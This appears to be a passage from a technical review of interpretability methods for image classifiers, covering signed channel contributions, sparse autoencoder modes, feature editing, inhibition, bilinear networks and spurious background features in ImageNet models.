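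A map of positive regions can still be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. When the researchers balanced the numbers of men and women in each group, accuracy on a fairer test set rose from 82% to 90%.

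However, a bright region doesn't show how much support a class has. Selvaraju and colleagues made tiny changes to a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat. The network became almost certain that the photograph showed an airliner and gave "boxer" a probability of about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They present this as robustness, and it is robustness for locating objects, but it also means that a reader can't tell from the map whether the network is close to choosing the class.

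### Channels that push both ways

In March 2026, Melander and colleagues published CODEC (contribution decomposition), a method that keeps the negative values. They ran all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs through ResNet-50. At the output of each of the network's 16 blocks, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to compute how much each channel at each position contributed to the logit of the class the network ranked first. Sundararajan and colleagues advise using more than ten steps. Increasing the number from 10 to 100 hardly changed the errors that Shrikumar and colleagues measured in the digit classifier, but ResNet-50 is much deeper.

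The resulting maps solve the previous section's problem of the ear detector and the blanket by showing two positive spots and one negative spot instead of three equally bright ones. In ResNet-50, Melander and colleagues found that a position where a channel fires strongly can lower the predicted class's score, and that many other active positions contribute almost nothing. At every depth, the contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than the activations, and increasingly so towards the output.

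A channel can also get a negative contribution because it fires less on the photograph than on the black image, even if its firing would raise the score. This happens because the formula multiplies the gradient by the change in activation from the black image to the photograph. It can't explain a negative value for a channel that fires strongly on the photograph and hardly at all on black.

Melander and colleagues summarise a channel by adding up its positive and negative contributions separately. If a channel contributes +2, +1, −2.5 and 0 at four positions, its positive part is 3 and its negative part is −2.5, so it contributed a lot in both directions. Summing all four values before splitting by sign gives a net effect of 0.5, which hides this. The main text describes splitting first, but a formula in the supplement sums first. Comparing positive and negative parts makes sense only if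 the split comes first, because a channel with one net value per image can't have both parts.

In the early blocks, channels with a large positive part also tended to have a large negative part. This correlation weakened with depth, until each channel's contribution was mostly positive or mostly negative. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar in neighbouring parts of a photograph, and that the network subtracts some of these responses from others to remove the repetition. Retinal cells do something similar when light in the centre of their receptive field excites them and light around it inhibits them.

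ResNet-50's architecture also offers a simpler explanation for part of the trend. Only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the last block, so a channel's contribution map there can hardly mix positive and negative values. Any network with this design would therefore lose some correlation towards the output, whatever its early layers detect. The design doesn't explain how gradual the change is.

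### Groups of channels that act together

Melander and colleagues then looked for groups of channels that contribute together. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions, after summing each channel over positions. It learns a set of patterns, called modes, each of which assigns a weight of zero or more to every channel. For each photograph it rebuilds the list of channel contributions c from a few modes:

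c ≈ Σ_i z_i × m_i

where m_i is a mode and z_i, its loading, says how much of that mode the photograph needs. In the main version there were three times as many modes as channels, and on average they captured 85% of the variance in the contributions. A second autoencoder, trained on the activations, did about as well on those (84%).

To relate the modes to classes, they correlated each mode's loadings over the 50,000 photographs with a list that had a one for each photograph of a given class and a zero for every other photograph. Modes learned from contributions correlated more strongly with classes than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle blocks. The contribution modes also correlated more strongly with classes than single channels did.

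The autoencoder never saw the class labels, as Melander and colleagues point out, but the contributions already contain information about the class because the formula uses the gradient of the predicted class. Suppose a channel has an activation of 2 on a photograph of a panda and on one of a tram, and its effect per unit is +1 on the panda logit and −0.5 on the tram logit. Its contributions are then 2 and −1, even though the activations are identical. For that reason alone, an autoencoder trained on contributions can separate the two photographs more easily. The higher correlation therefore results partly from how contributions are calculated, and is weaker evidence than it looks that the modes are better units for describing the network.

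Because the target is the top logit alone, a channel that raises the runner-up's logit even more than the top one still gets a positive contribution. When the network misclassifies a photograph, the contributions are to the wrong class's logit. Melander and colleagues chose a single target because separate contributions for each of 1,000 classes would have made the data unmanageable. They also tried the difference between the top two logits, which avoids the first problem. They report that these contributions were about as sparse and that an autoencoder could reconstruct them well, but they used the top logit for the experiments below.

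The modes also leave out inhibition, although the maps were built to show it. Melander and colleagues trained the autoencoder only on the positive parts of the maps, so a mode can show which channels jointly raise a score but not which ones lower it.

To see what a mode responds to, they traced its channels' contributions back to the pixels and used the result to mask the photograph. The tracing used a formula that takes less computation and assumes the whole network is linear along the route. They again kept only the positive values, and they raised the contrast sevenfold. Two modes in the seventh layer that correlated with "violin" picked out shiny wood and hands, including in photographs of other classes. The masks are good for guessing what a mode detects, but a region's brightness does not reliably measure how much it added to the score.

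### Removing the black widow

Even with integrated gradients, a contribution is calculated without changing any neuron, and the table above shows how far it can be from the effect of removing one. Melander and colleagues therefore also ran ablations, although they call the contribution a direct causal measure.

For the class "black widow", a spider, the researchers removed the channels with the largest weights in the two modes that correlated best with the class. Removing 2% of the channels, which would be about 20 in a layer of 1,024, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left accuracy on other classes largely intact. Over many classes, removing channels picked from contribution modes affected the target class more selectively than removing those picked from activation modes, and fewer channels had to be removed to stop the network from recognising the class. The ablations became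 much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks. In the later blocks, removing the channels of all modes that correlated with dogs in general stopped the network from recognising dogs.

This is the best evidence in the study. The unharmed classes are a proper control, because removing important channels at random would have hurt them too. The comparison with activation modes shows that measuring the effect on the output helped to find the right channels.

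The reverse experiment is harder to interpret. When Melander and colleagues kept only the selected channels and removed all the others, the network still labelled black widows correctly but failed on everything else. Accuracy here is the share of black widow photographs that get the right label, so a damaged network that labelled every photograph "black widow" would score 100% on that class and zero on the others. The result therefore doesn't show that the remaining channels can tell a black widow from anything else.

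The ablations also don't test the sign or size of individual contributions. They show that a group of channels matters for a class, but a group can matter even if the contributions assigned to its channels are wrong. The natural check would be to remove one channel on one photograph and compare the drop in the logit with the predicted drop, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did for GoogLeNet.

### Weaker results on a transformer

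Melander and colleagues repeated the analysis on ViT-B, a vision transformer with 12 blocks. The network keeps a list of numbers for each image patch. Each block adds to these numbers twice, once with attention, which moves information between patches, and once with a small network called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. The researchers treated the patches as positions and each entry in the list as a channel, and used the probability of the top class as the target instead of its logit.

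Removing channels from the transformer had less effect than in ResNet-50. This is unsurprising for attention layers and MLPs, because the running list carries earlier information past them. Removing an entire attention layer or MLP lowered performance by only about 10%. Because information can bypass these layers, completeness fails for them and holds only for the running list. The method also assumes that a given number in the list represents the same thing for every patch. Convolution forces a channel to detect the same pattern everywhere, but a transformer has no such constraint, and Melander and colleagues suspect that summing over patches isn't the right approach.

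In ViT-B, the correlations with classes were also the reverse of those in ResNet-50. Activation modes correlated with classes more strongly than contribution modes did, yet removing the channels of contribution modes did more specific damage. In the deeper half of the network, removing the channels that activation modes pointed to in the running list even hurt other classes more than the intended one. A mode can therefore correlate strongly with a class without helping the network choose it. The samples were small (ten classes per trial, ten photographs per class and six trials per layer), but the finding is a reason for caution about the ResNet-50 results too, where correlation with classes was one of the main arguments for contribution modes.

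### Editing a feature to measure its effect

*SALVE*, published in December 2025, applies a sparse autoencoder to the activations just before the last layer, then changes the network's weights to find out what each feature does. The main experiments use ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, retrained on ten ImageNet classes. A class's main feature is the one most strongly and consistently active on photographs of that class. This selection does not measure the feature's effect on the network's output, so the evidence linking the feature to the class comes from changing the weights.

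The edit shrinks the last layer's weights in proportion to how closely each channel is tied to the feature:

new w_cj = w_cj × max(0, 1 − s × |d_j|)

Here w_cj is the weight from channel j to class c, d_j is the autoencoder's weight from the feature to that channel, and s sets the strength of the edit. With s = 2, a channel with d_j = 0.5 loses all its influence, and one with d_j = 0.1 keeps 80% of it. Replacing the minus sign with a plus strengthens the feature. Because the factor is the same for every class, the edit amounts to scaling some channels down or up, so it also affects whatever else those channels encode.

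Suppressing the main church feature cut accuracy on churches to nearly zero but barely affected the other nine classes. The network had labelled a photograph of both a church and a golf ball as "church". Either suppressing the church feature or strengthening the golf ball feature changed the label to "golf ball".

The photographs that most activated a feature for towers showed churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing the feature lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but left churches largely unaffected, and strengthening it raised accuracy on petrol pumps. Someone who saw only the photographs would probably link the feature to churches. *SALVE* attributes the difference between the two classes to churches having other recognisable features, such as stained glass. The same redundancy appears in the last row of the table above, where removing one of two sufficient neurons changes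 nothing. The tower feature may well raise the church logit, and the experiment shows only that the network can recognise churches without it.

Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy on chainsaws, and strengthening it lowered that accuracy. *SALVE* concludes that the feature inhibits "chainsaw". But the same result could occur even if the feature had no effect on the chainsaw logit, because a lower petrol pump logit would make "chainsaw" the top prediction in a few close cases.

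*SALVE* also calculates, for each photograph, how strong the edit must be to bring the class's logit to zero, not counting the bias. Zero has no special meaning for a logit, since the model stops predicting a class when another class's logit becomes higher. In ResNet-18, this threshold was nevertheless close to the strength at which accuracy on the class fell by half. In a vision transformer, accuracy fell well before the logit reached zero.

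The edits worked less cleanly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Several classes often shared a feature, including one that responded to babies, boys and girls, and strong edits did more damage to other classes. The results also depended on how many photographs the network processed at a time during training. With 8 to 16, edits could suppress every class, but with 64 to 128 they could fully suppress only some. Neat features for each class therefore depend partly on how the network was trained, and they are probably less common than the ten-class experiment suggests.

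### Describing the contributing neurons in words

The other method from December 2025 does begin with the effect on the class. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* introduces TEXTER, which explains one prediction as follows:

1. Compute each neuron's contribution to the class logit with integrated gradients, using 100 steps along a straight line from zero to the neuron's activation on the photograph.
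2. Select the six neurons with the largest contributions.
3. Draw one picture that activates all six, using MACO.
4. Compare the picture with a list of short phrases in CLIP, the model that matches images with text, and report the closest ones.

In the main experiments, the neurons come from just before a linear last layer. In this case, integrated gradients reduce to activation times weight, so one step gives the same result as a hundred.

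For a photograph of a cat among cushions, an older method that describes the network's features as a whole gave "cushions", while TEXTER gave "whisker spots". A user can also choose which class to explain. In one example, a network mistook a water snake for a stick insect. TEXTER's phrases for "stick insect" included "slender antennae", which suggests that the network mistook background twigs for insect parts. Its phrases for "water snake" included "slithering through vegetation".

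When the pictures were fed back into the networks as a check, ResNet-50 assigned 92% of them to the class it had originally predicted. A vision transformer did so for only 11%, but this rose to 99% when TEXTER selected six features of a sparse autoencoder instead of six neurons. This suggests that single neurons are poor units for explaining that transformer. For ResNet-50, using the autoencoder lowered the share to 83%.

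A picture that activates neurons chosen because they raise the class logit can be expected to score high. A high score shows that the drawing worked, but not that the picture matches the evidence in the particular photograph. If the same six neurons rank highest for most photographs of a class, the picture describes the class in general.

The words are less reliable than the pictures. TEXTER can only choose from about 130 phrases per class. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name, and a model that sees the photograph writes the other 30. Any phrase on the list is likely to sound sensible, whatever the neurons detect. One of the phrases for the water snake was "venomous look", which doesn't really describe a visual pattern.

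The study compared TEXTER's phrases with phrases drawn at random from the same list. Another model marked the region of the photograph that best fitted each phrase, and the program gradually added that region to a blank image. If the phrases describe the network's evidence, the class score should rise quickly. For ResNet-50, the score averaged 0.490 with TEXTER's phrases and 0.482 with random ones as the regions were added. The difference was somewhat clearer when the regions were deleted from the photograph, with averages of 0.280 and 0.300, where lower is better. TEXTER did better than random phrases on all five networks, but its margin for ResNet-50 is so small that a phrase such as "whisker spots" is best treated as a guess about what the six neurons have in common.

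## Patterns that count against a class

An explanation built only from neurons that raise a class score leaves out part of the evidence. A network may recognise an Irish setter partly because the photograph doesn't show a spaniel's snout. *What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) calls this an encoded absence. A neuron encodes the absence of a pattern when adding that pattern to an image lowers the neuron's activation.

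A neuron whose activation falls when a pattern appears needs a negative weight from a detector of that pattern and some other source of activation, such as a second detector or the bias. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(3 × coat − 2 × snout), where "coat" detects a setter's coat, "snout" detects a spaniel's snout, and each detector outputs 1 when its pattern is present. The neuron outputs 3 for the coat alone and 1 for both. On a photograph of a setter, the snout detector outputs 0, so a contribution map shows only the coat. An image computed to maximise the neuron's activation also shows only the coat, because a snout would lower the activation.

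Hesse and colleagues suggest two changes to the usual tools. They would compute contributions to a class on photographs of other classes, where the opposing pattern can appear, and look for images that minimise the neuron's value before the ReLU. In ResNet-50, they found channels that detect parts of one class and are inhibited by similar classes. One channel important for "Border Collie" responded least to patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed.

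### What a minimising image can show

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, question whether minimising a neuron is useful, because a ReLU turns both −1 and −100 into zero. Pushing a neuron further below zero therefore doesn't lower the training loss, and the image that minimises the neuron may be an accident. This objection applies to hidden neurons but not to logits, which go to the softmax without a ReLU.

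They also doubt that people can make sense of these images. In the first layer of InceptionV1, the minimising images are roughly the maximising ones with the colours reversed, so orange above black becomes black above orange. In later layers the two sets look unrelated. To test this, Hamblin and colleagues showed 48 people six image patches that strongly activated a feature, then asked them to pick the most and least activating of nine new patches. Participants were good at identifying the most activating patch in all three layers tested, but were significantly better at identifying the least activating one in the first layer than in the two later layers.

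In the later layers, people can't easily guess what inhibits a feature from what excites it. Participants never saw a set of inhibiting patches, though, so those patches may still have something in common.

Hesse and colleagues tested whether such patches matter to the network. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted into each a small patch that activated the channel least. The average activation fell from 2.98 to 0.94 in VGG19, an older convolutional network, and from 0.18 to 0.03 in ResNet-50. Random patches lowered it only to 2.68 and 0.16. The patches therefore inhibit the channels even when the preferred pattern is present, which is when inhibition is useful. The result was less clear for a vision transformer, whose average fell from −0.14 to −0.24, because even the most activating patches lowered it to −0.17.

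Overlooking opposing patterns can also spoil an attempt to fix a network. Hesse and colleagues trained a network to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, using images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it. A standard remedy penalises the patch's contribution to the benign logit. With this remedy, the network still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the patch appeared beside them, because the patch now lowered the malignant logit, which with two classes has the same effect as raising the benign one. Penalising both contributions raised the figure to 43%. The same network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, so the patch still had a large effect, although Hesse and colleagues consider the bias largely removed.

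### Networks whose weights show the sign

One way to avoid the problems with ReLUs is to build a network without them. Pearce and colleagues, whose network recovered the rule in Casper's digit puzzle, use a bilinear layer. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the input and multiplies them. For an input x with pixels x_i, the logit for class c is

logit_c = Σ_k p_ck × (w_k · x) × (v_k · x)

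where w_k and v_k are the two lists of weights of unit k, and p_ck is the weight from the unit to the class. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for every pair of pixels:

logit_c = Σ_ij Q_ij × x_i × x_j, with Q_ij = Σ_k p_ck × w_ki × v_kj

An expression of this kind is called a quadratic form. (The actual network first passes the pixels through a linear layer, which changes the numbers in Q but not the form of the expression.)

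Because x_i × x_j equals x_j × x_i, only the sum of Q_ij and Q_ji affects the logit. We can therefore replace both entries with their average, which makes Q symmetric. Any symmetric matrix can be broken down into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with a number called an eigenvalue. Writing e_m for the eigenvectors and λ_m for the eigenvalues, the logit becomes

logit_c = Σ_m λ_m × (e_m · x)²

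Each term is an eigenvalue times a square, and a square is never negative, so terms with positive eigenvalues can only raise the logit and terms with negative eigenvalues can only lower it. This is exact for every image, unlike activation times gradient.

Each eigenvector has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image, with positive values in blue and negative ones in red. The colours don't show support and opposition, because swapping them only changes the sign of e_m · x, which leaves its square the same. A stroke that covers only the blue area or only the red area produces a large term, while a stroke that covers both produces a small one. In the network for Casper's puzzle, a single eigenvector could therefore replace both the "1" and the "anti-1" neurons.

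Two pixels are enough to show how this works. Suppose a single hidden unit multiplies pixel x₁ by pixel x₂, and its weight to the class is 2, so the logit is 2x₁x₂. The symmetric matrix has zeros on its diagonal and ones elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1, so

logit = (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − (x₁ − x₂)²/2

| Image | Supporting term | Opposing term | Logit |
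|---|---|---|---|
| Both pixels dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One pixel bright | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Both pixels bright | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first eigenvector detects brightness and the second detects a difference between the pixels. The second term opposes the class even though the network has no negative weights. When only one pixel is bright, this term cancels the support from the first, so the logit is 0, the same as for a dark image, and the bright pixel isn't evidence against the class. Whether a pattern lowers the logit overall depends on the sum of all the terms.

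### What the digits look like

On MNIST, only a few eigenvalues per digit are large. For the digit "5", the first two supporting eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the lower part. Pearce and colleagues found the opposing eigenvectors harder to interpret, but these generally show something that a "5" lacks, such as an upward curve at the top right. The main opposing eigenvector for "4" shows a stroke that would turn a "4" into a "9".

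Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors for each digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. The top eigenvectors were also similar across training runs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9. The images are clear partly because Pearce and colleagues added noise to the digits during training. Without noise, the eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge, which revealed overfitting.

To check that the patterns matter, Pearce and colleagues used supporting eigenvectors to compute masks that they added to the digits. These masks fooled the network more often than scrambled versions did. They didn't run the same test on the opposing eigenvectors. An opposing term lowers the logit by construction, but the description of its pattern as "a stroke that would make a 9" comes from looking at the picture.

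Opposing terms also need to be compared across classes, because subtracting the same amount from all ten logits changes no probability. Decomposing the difference between two digits' matrices would cancel such shared terms. For one badly drawn "5", the supporting terms were about equally large for "5", "6" and "8", and the network predicted "5" because the opposing terms lowered its logit least.

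A network without a ReLU loses little accuracy on such simple images. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) reports 97.80% accuracy on MNIST for a bilinear network and 97.70% for a similar network with a ReLU. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the bilinear network reached 84.61% and the ReLU network 84.22%, but the best alternative to the ReLU reached 86.81%.

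### A "3" that looks like a "9"

Stacking bilinear layers makes the formula grow quickly. One layer multiplies pixels in pairs, a second multiplies those products in pairs, and a third produces products of up to eight pixels. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for simplifying such networks by keeping only the directions in each layer that matter most to the output of the whole network.

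Dooms and colleagues tested a three-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. It reached about 85% accuracy, roughly two percentage points below a comparable ReLU network. They could remove about 70% of its dimensions without losing accuracy, and about 90% with only a small loss. The first two layers were almost linear. They mostly multiplied patterns by a constant that the researchers had added to each layer's input, and summed the results. This let the researchers trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels. Because the early layers are not exactly linear, the resulting pictures are approximations, unlike those for the single-layer network.

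The opposing eigenvectors also tend to show a stroke that would change the digit. For "5", this stroke closes the top part, which would make the digit look like a "9".

One photograph of a "3" looks a lot like a "9", and the feature with the largest positive effect supports "9". However, many features with small effects together lower the logit for "9" enough to leave "3" slightly ahead. Someone who looked only at the largest features would predict the wrong digit. Explaining a close call like this may therefore require the small effects, even though accuracy stays good after heavy pruning. Most images aren't close calls, so a network can lose many small effects and still label nearly all of them correctly.

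The approach is also spreading beyond images. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) cites bilinear language models that perform about as well as standard ones. Still, most image classifiers in use have ReLUs or similar functions, and those classifiers need another method for finding the signs.

### Images that excite and inhibit a neuron at once

Hamblin and colleagues argue that inhibition matters most when something else is exciting the neuron. They therefore study "maximally tense images", which do both strongly. To find them, they multiply each activation h_i in the preceding layer by the gradient of the target neuron's value a before its ReLU, and add up the positive and negative results separately:

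s_i = h_i × ∂a/∂h_i

E⁺ = Σ_i max(0, s_i)  and  E⁻ = Σ_i max(0, −s_i)

A tense image has large excitation E⁺ and large inhibition E⁻. If a is close to E⁺ − E⁻, we can also estimate what the neuron's activation would have been without inhibition. The numbers below are invented.

| Image | E⁺ | E⁻ | Before ReLU | After ReLU | After ReLU, no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred pattern | 9 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
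| Inhibiting pattern | 1 | 9 | −8 | 0 | 1 |
| Both patterns | 9 | 10 | −1 | 0 | 9 |
| Plain surface | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last three images all produce an output of zero, but for different reasons. Minimising the neuron would find the second image, where inhibition hardly changes the output. In the third, the tense image, the neuron would have fired strongly without inhibition.

The method assumes that a is close to E⁺ − E⁻. Hamblin and colleagues tested this for 20 class logits on all the ImageNet validation images. In several networks, estimates computed from most hidden layers correlated almost perfectly with the actual logits, but estimates computed from the pixels correlated poorly. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, also weakened the correlation, so the estimates would need checking in the many networks that use it, including ResNet-50.

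Their main example is an InceptionV1 neuron that detects curves. Curves in one orientation excite it, and curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it. Some tense images contain both kinds in different places, which is easy to see on a map that shows excitation in red and inhibition in blue. In others, different channels excite and inhibit the neuron at the same position. The map shows that position in green, and the viewer can't tell which aspect of the image excites the neuron and which inhibits it. The signed maps that Melander and colleagues made for ResNet-50 have a similar limitation if one adds up the channels at each position.

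To separate the two effects, Hamblin and colleagues compute two pictures from one photograph. They optimise the first until its activations in the preceding layer point in the same direction as the positive values of s_i, then do the same for the second using the absolute values of the negative ones. The first picture shows what excited the neuron, and the second shows what inhibited it. The optimisation can start from noise or from the photograph itself.

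The optimised images might not affect the neuron as intended, since the gradients came from a different image. Hamblin and colleagues checked this on 20 neurons in each of five layers, using ten tense images per neuron. The exciting optimised images raised the activations and the inhibiting ones lowered them, as intended, but this doesn't confirm that they resemble what was in the photograph.

Hamblin and colleagues adapted the activation atlas to give an overview of one neuron. Their attribution atlas arranges images by how they excite or inhibit the neuron, instead of by their activations. They computed the values s_i for 100,000 ImageNet training images and kept the 10,000 with the largest values overall. The layout, the averaging within grid cells and the pictures follow the activation atlas. A coloured border shows how strongly each picture activates the neuron.

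The minimising image for one InceptionV1 neuron suggested that coarse patterns without fine detail inhibit it. The useful part of the atlas was the region where this inhibition met excitation and kept the activation moderate on images that would otherwise have activated the neuron strongly. The atlas therefore suggests what the negative weights are for, which the minimising image could not.

### Inhibition that only cancels interference

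Even on a tense image, inhibition may not be evidence against anything. If the superposition hypothesis is right and features share neurons, a detector that takes input from a shared neuron also responds to unrelated features. A negative weight can cancel the resulting error.

Suppose channel A fires for fur and for wheels, and channel B fires for wheels and for windows. Each pattern adds 1 to every channel that fires for it. A dog detector outputs ReLU(2A − 2B).

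- Fur alone gives 2.
- Wheels alone give 2 − 2 = 0.
- Fur and wheels together give 4 − 2 = 2, the same as fur alone.

A photograph of wheels produces an excitation of 2 and an inhibition of 2, just like a tense image, but the two cancel, so wheels have no effect on the detector. The weight of −2 only removes the false signal that wheels send through channel A, so it doesn't mean that wheels count against dogs. One drawback is that fur next to a window gives 0, but this matters little if the two rarely appear together.

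Hamblin and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks trained to output the absolute values of six numbers, most of which were zero at any time. This takes 12 hidden neurons, two per number, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With 12 neurons, each input affected only its own output. With 10, 8 or 6, an input also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects cancelled. These networks still gave nearly correct answers when few inputs were active, but the errors grew when more were active at once.

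Other inhibition is necessary no matter how many neurons the network has. In a second experiment, the networks had to detect when exactly one of two inputs was on. One hidden neuron can signal that at least one input is on, but another must inhibit the output when both inputs are on. In the smaller networks, this necessary inhibition and the interference looked the same in the attributions.

Nobody knows a real classifier's correct computation in advance, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign that features share neurons. If they do, one image should excite and inhibit many unrelated neurons in the next layer. For 20 neurons in each of several layers of InceptionV1, they listed the images with the largest attributions. They divided the number of different images by the total number of entries on the lists. The result is 1 if no image appears twice, and 0.05 if all 20 lists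 are identical.

The result was close to 1 in every layer for lists based on activation, but fell substantially in the deeper layers for lists based on attribution. Some images ranked among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. These images typically showed one prominent thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, so they are unlikely to have ranked high just because they contained many objects.

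This fits the interference explanation but doesn't prove it. A dog's face might inhibit many detectors because it is real evidence against many other objects. The lists also rank images by the total size of the attributions, so an image can rank high without both exciting and inhibiting a neuron.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the same problem in the weights themselves by training two copies of a toy network from different random starting points. The weights that served the task agreed between the copies, but the interference weights did not. In a more complicated toy network, the two kinds overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights wouldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary.

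In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) later found interference in a small language model trained on ordinary text. They removed connections between the model's features and measured the effect on its predictions. The strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" favoured the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the connection could only harm predictions. But some strong negative weights were useful. One feature detected line breaks in computer code. The surrounding text excited it about as much at other blank characters, and negative weights kept it from firing there.

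## Sand, water and other background cues in ImageNet classifiers

A neuron can raise a class score by responding to something other than the object. A network trained on photographs of ducks on ponds may recognise a duck partly by the water, much as noodles raised the score for wok in InceptionV1. Test accuracy usually won't reveal this, because the ducks in the test photographs are on ponds too. Finding such spurious features is probably the main practical use of linking neurons to classes.

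### Asking people about five neurons per class

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for spurious features with the help of crowd workers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Take the training photographs that the network assigns to a class, average each last-layer neuron's activation over them, and multiply by the neuron's weight to the class. Because the last layer is linear, this gives the neuron's exact mean contribution to the logit.
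2. Keep the five neurons with the largest mean contributions.
3. For each neuron, show workers the five photographs from that set that activate it most, heat maps of where it fires, and copies of the photographs altered to raise its activation.
4. Ask whether the pattern belongs to the main object, a separate object or the background. Five workers answer, and the majority decides.

When a heat map covers several things, the altered copies help show which one the neuron responds to. One map covered both a cougar and some wires, and altering the image to raise the neuron's activation showed that it responded to the wires. Singla and Feizi made the copies with a "robust" ResNet-50, which had been trained on images altered to make it misclassify them. Such networks are less accurate, but their gradients produce changes that people can recognise.

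An earlier method picked the neurons that best predicted the network's mistakes. Singla and Feizi rejected this method because a network that always successfully uses water to recognise ducks makes no mistakes on ducks, so the method would never find the neuron that responds to water.

The study covered 232 classes and the five top-ranked neurons for each, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Workers judged the neuron spurious for the class in 160 pairs and "core", meaning that its visual pattern was part of the object, in the other 1,000. At least one neuron was spurious in 93 classes, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Spurious neurons were more common at ranks four and five, so a longer list would probably contain more of them.

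Five photographs are a small basis for a judgement, so Singla and Feizi took the 65 photographs of the class that activated each spurious neuron most. They then asked workers whether the top five and bottom five of these showed the same pattern. For 152 of the 160 neurons (95%), most workers said they did. The 95% figure measures how consistently the neurons respond to one thing, not how often the workers agreed with each other.

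*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the search to all 1,000 classes and found that 630 of the 5,000 class-neuron pairs were spurious. These pairs involved 357 classes, and in 15 of those classes all five neurons were spurious. The consistency check succeeded for 86.8% of the spurious pairs and 96.5% of the core ones, so the spurious labels are somewhat less reliable.

### Adding noise to the water

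All these neurons belong to one robust network. To find out whether ordinary networks use the same patterns, Singla and Feizi turned each neuron's activation map into a mask m, with values from 0 to 1, and added random noise z where the mask was strong:

noisy image = x + σ × z × m

An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the photographs of drakes (male ducks). Adding noise to any spurious region, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while adding it to any core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. The noise level was σ = 0.25, at which a person can still see everything in the photograph.

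The water may not fully explain this result. The masks are soft, so some of the noise may fall on the duck's outline. The photographs also differ between neurons, and those that most activate a water neuron may show a lot of water and a small duck. Singla and Feizi repeated the test with similar amounts of noise for each neuron and found similar trends, which rules out the amount of noise as the cause but not these other two explanations.

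In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious pattern lowered accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core pattern. This criterion is lenient because a class can meet it even if the network relies heavily on the class's other core patterns. Over all the classes, four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as on core regions.

A classifier can be equally accurate on two classes but rely on the surroundings much more for one than the other. ResNet-50 correctly classified every clean photograph of a triumphal arch and every one of an ostrich. With strong noise on the spurious regions (σ = 2), it still correctly classified about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

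### From single neurons to components

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) object that single neurons are poor units for this search. The robust ResNet-50 has 2,048 last-layer neurons for 1,000 classes, so some neurons are core for one class and spurious for another. Much the same photographs also often activate the top five neurons for a class most strongly.

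Ranking neurons by their mean contribution to a class's logit can miss a cue that appears in only some of the class's photographs. A bird feeder is visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds. If a neuron adds 4 to the hummingbird logit in those photographs and nothing in the others, its mean contribution is 0.6, so it ranks below a neuron that adds 0.7 in every photograph. The top five neurons for "hummingbird" did not include one for feeders.

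Neuhaus and colleagues therefore look for what varies within a class. For each training photograph of class c, they list every neuron's contribution, u_j = w_cj × a_j, and subtract the class average ū_j. They then apply principal component analysis, the method that gave the V-shaped plot of the digit classifier. Each component l is a direction with one entry v_lj per neuron, and its contribution to the logit is

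α_l = (Σ_j v_lj) × Σ_j v_lj × (u_j − ū_j)

The second factor measures how far the photograph lies along the direction, and the first converts that distance into a change in the logit. Adding everything up recovers the logit exactly:

logit_c = b_c + Σ_j ū_j + Σ_l α_l

For example, suppose two neurons have average contributions of 3 and 2, and both contribute 6 on a photograph with a feeder. The differences from the average are 3 and 4. Along the feeder component's direction, (0.6, 0.8), the photograph's coordinate is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The direction's entries sum to 1.4, so α = 5 × 1.4 = 7. For the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6), α = 0. The feeder component therefore accounts for the whole increase of 7, while the individual neurons account for 3 and 4 of it.

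To picture a component, they start from a plain grey image and change it, within a set limit, to maximise α. This is stricter than altering a photograph that already shows the pattern, because the pattern has to come from the network. They then check whether the network assigns the picture to the class with high confidence. If a picture of a feeder without a bird gets a high hummingbird score, the feeder may be enough to trigger the class.

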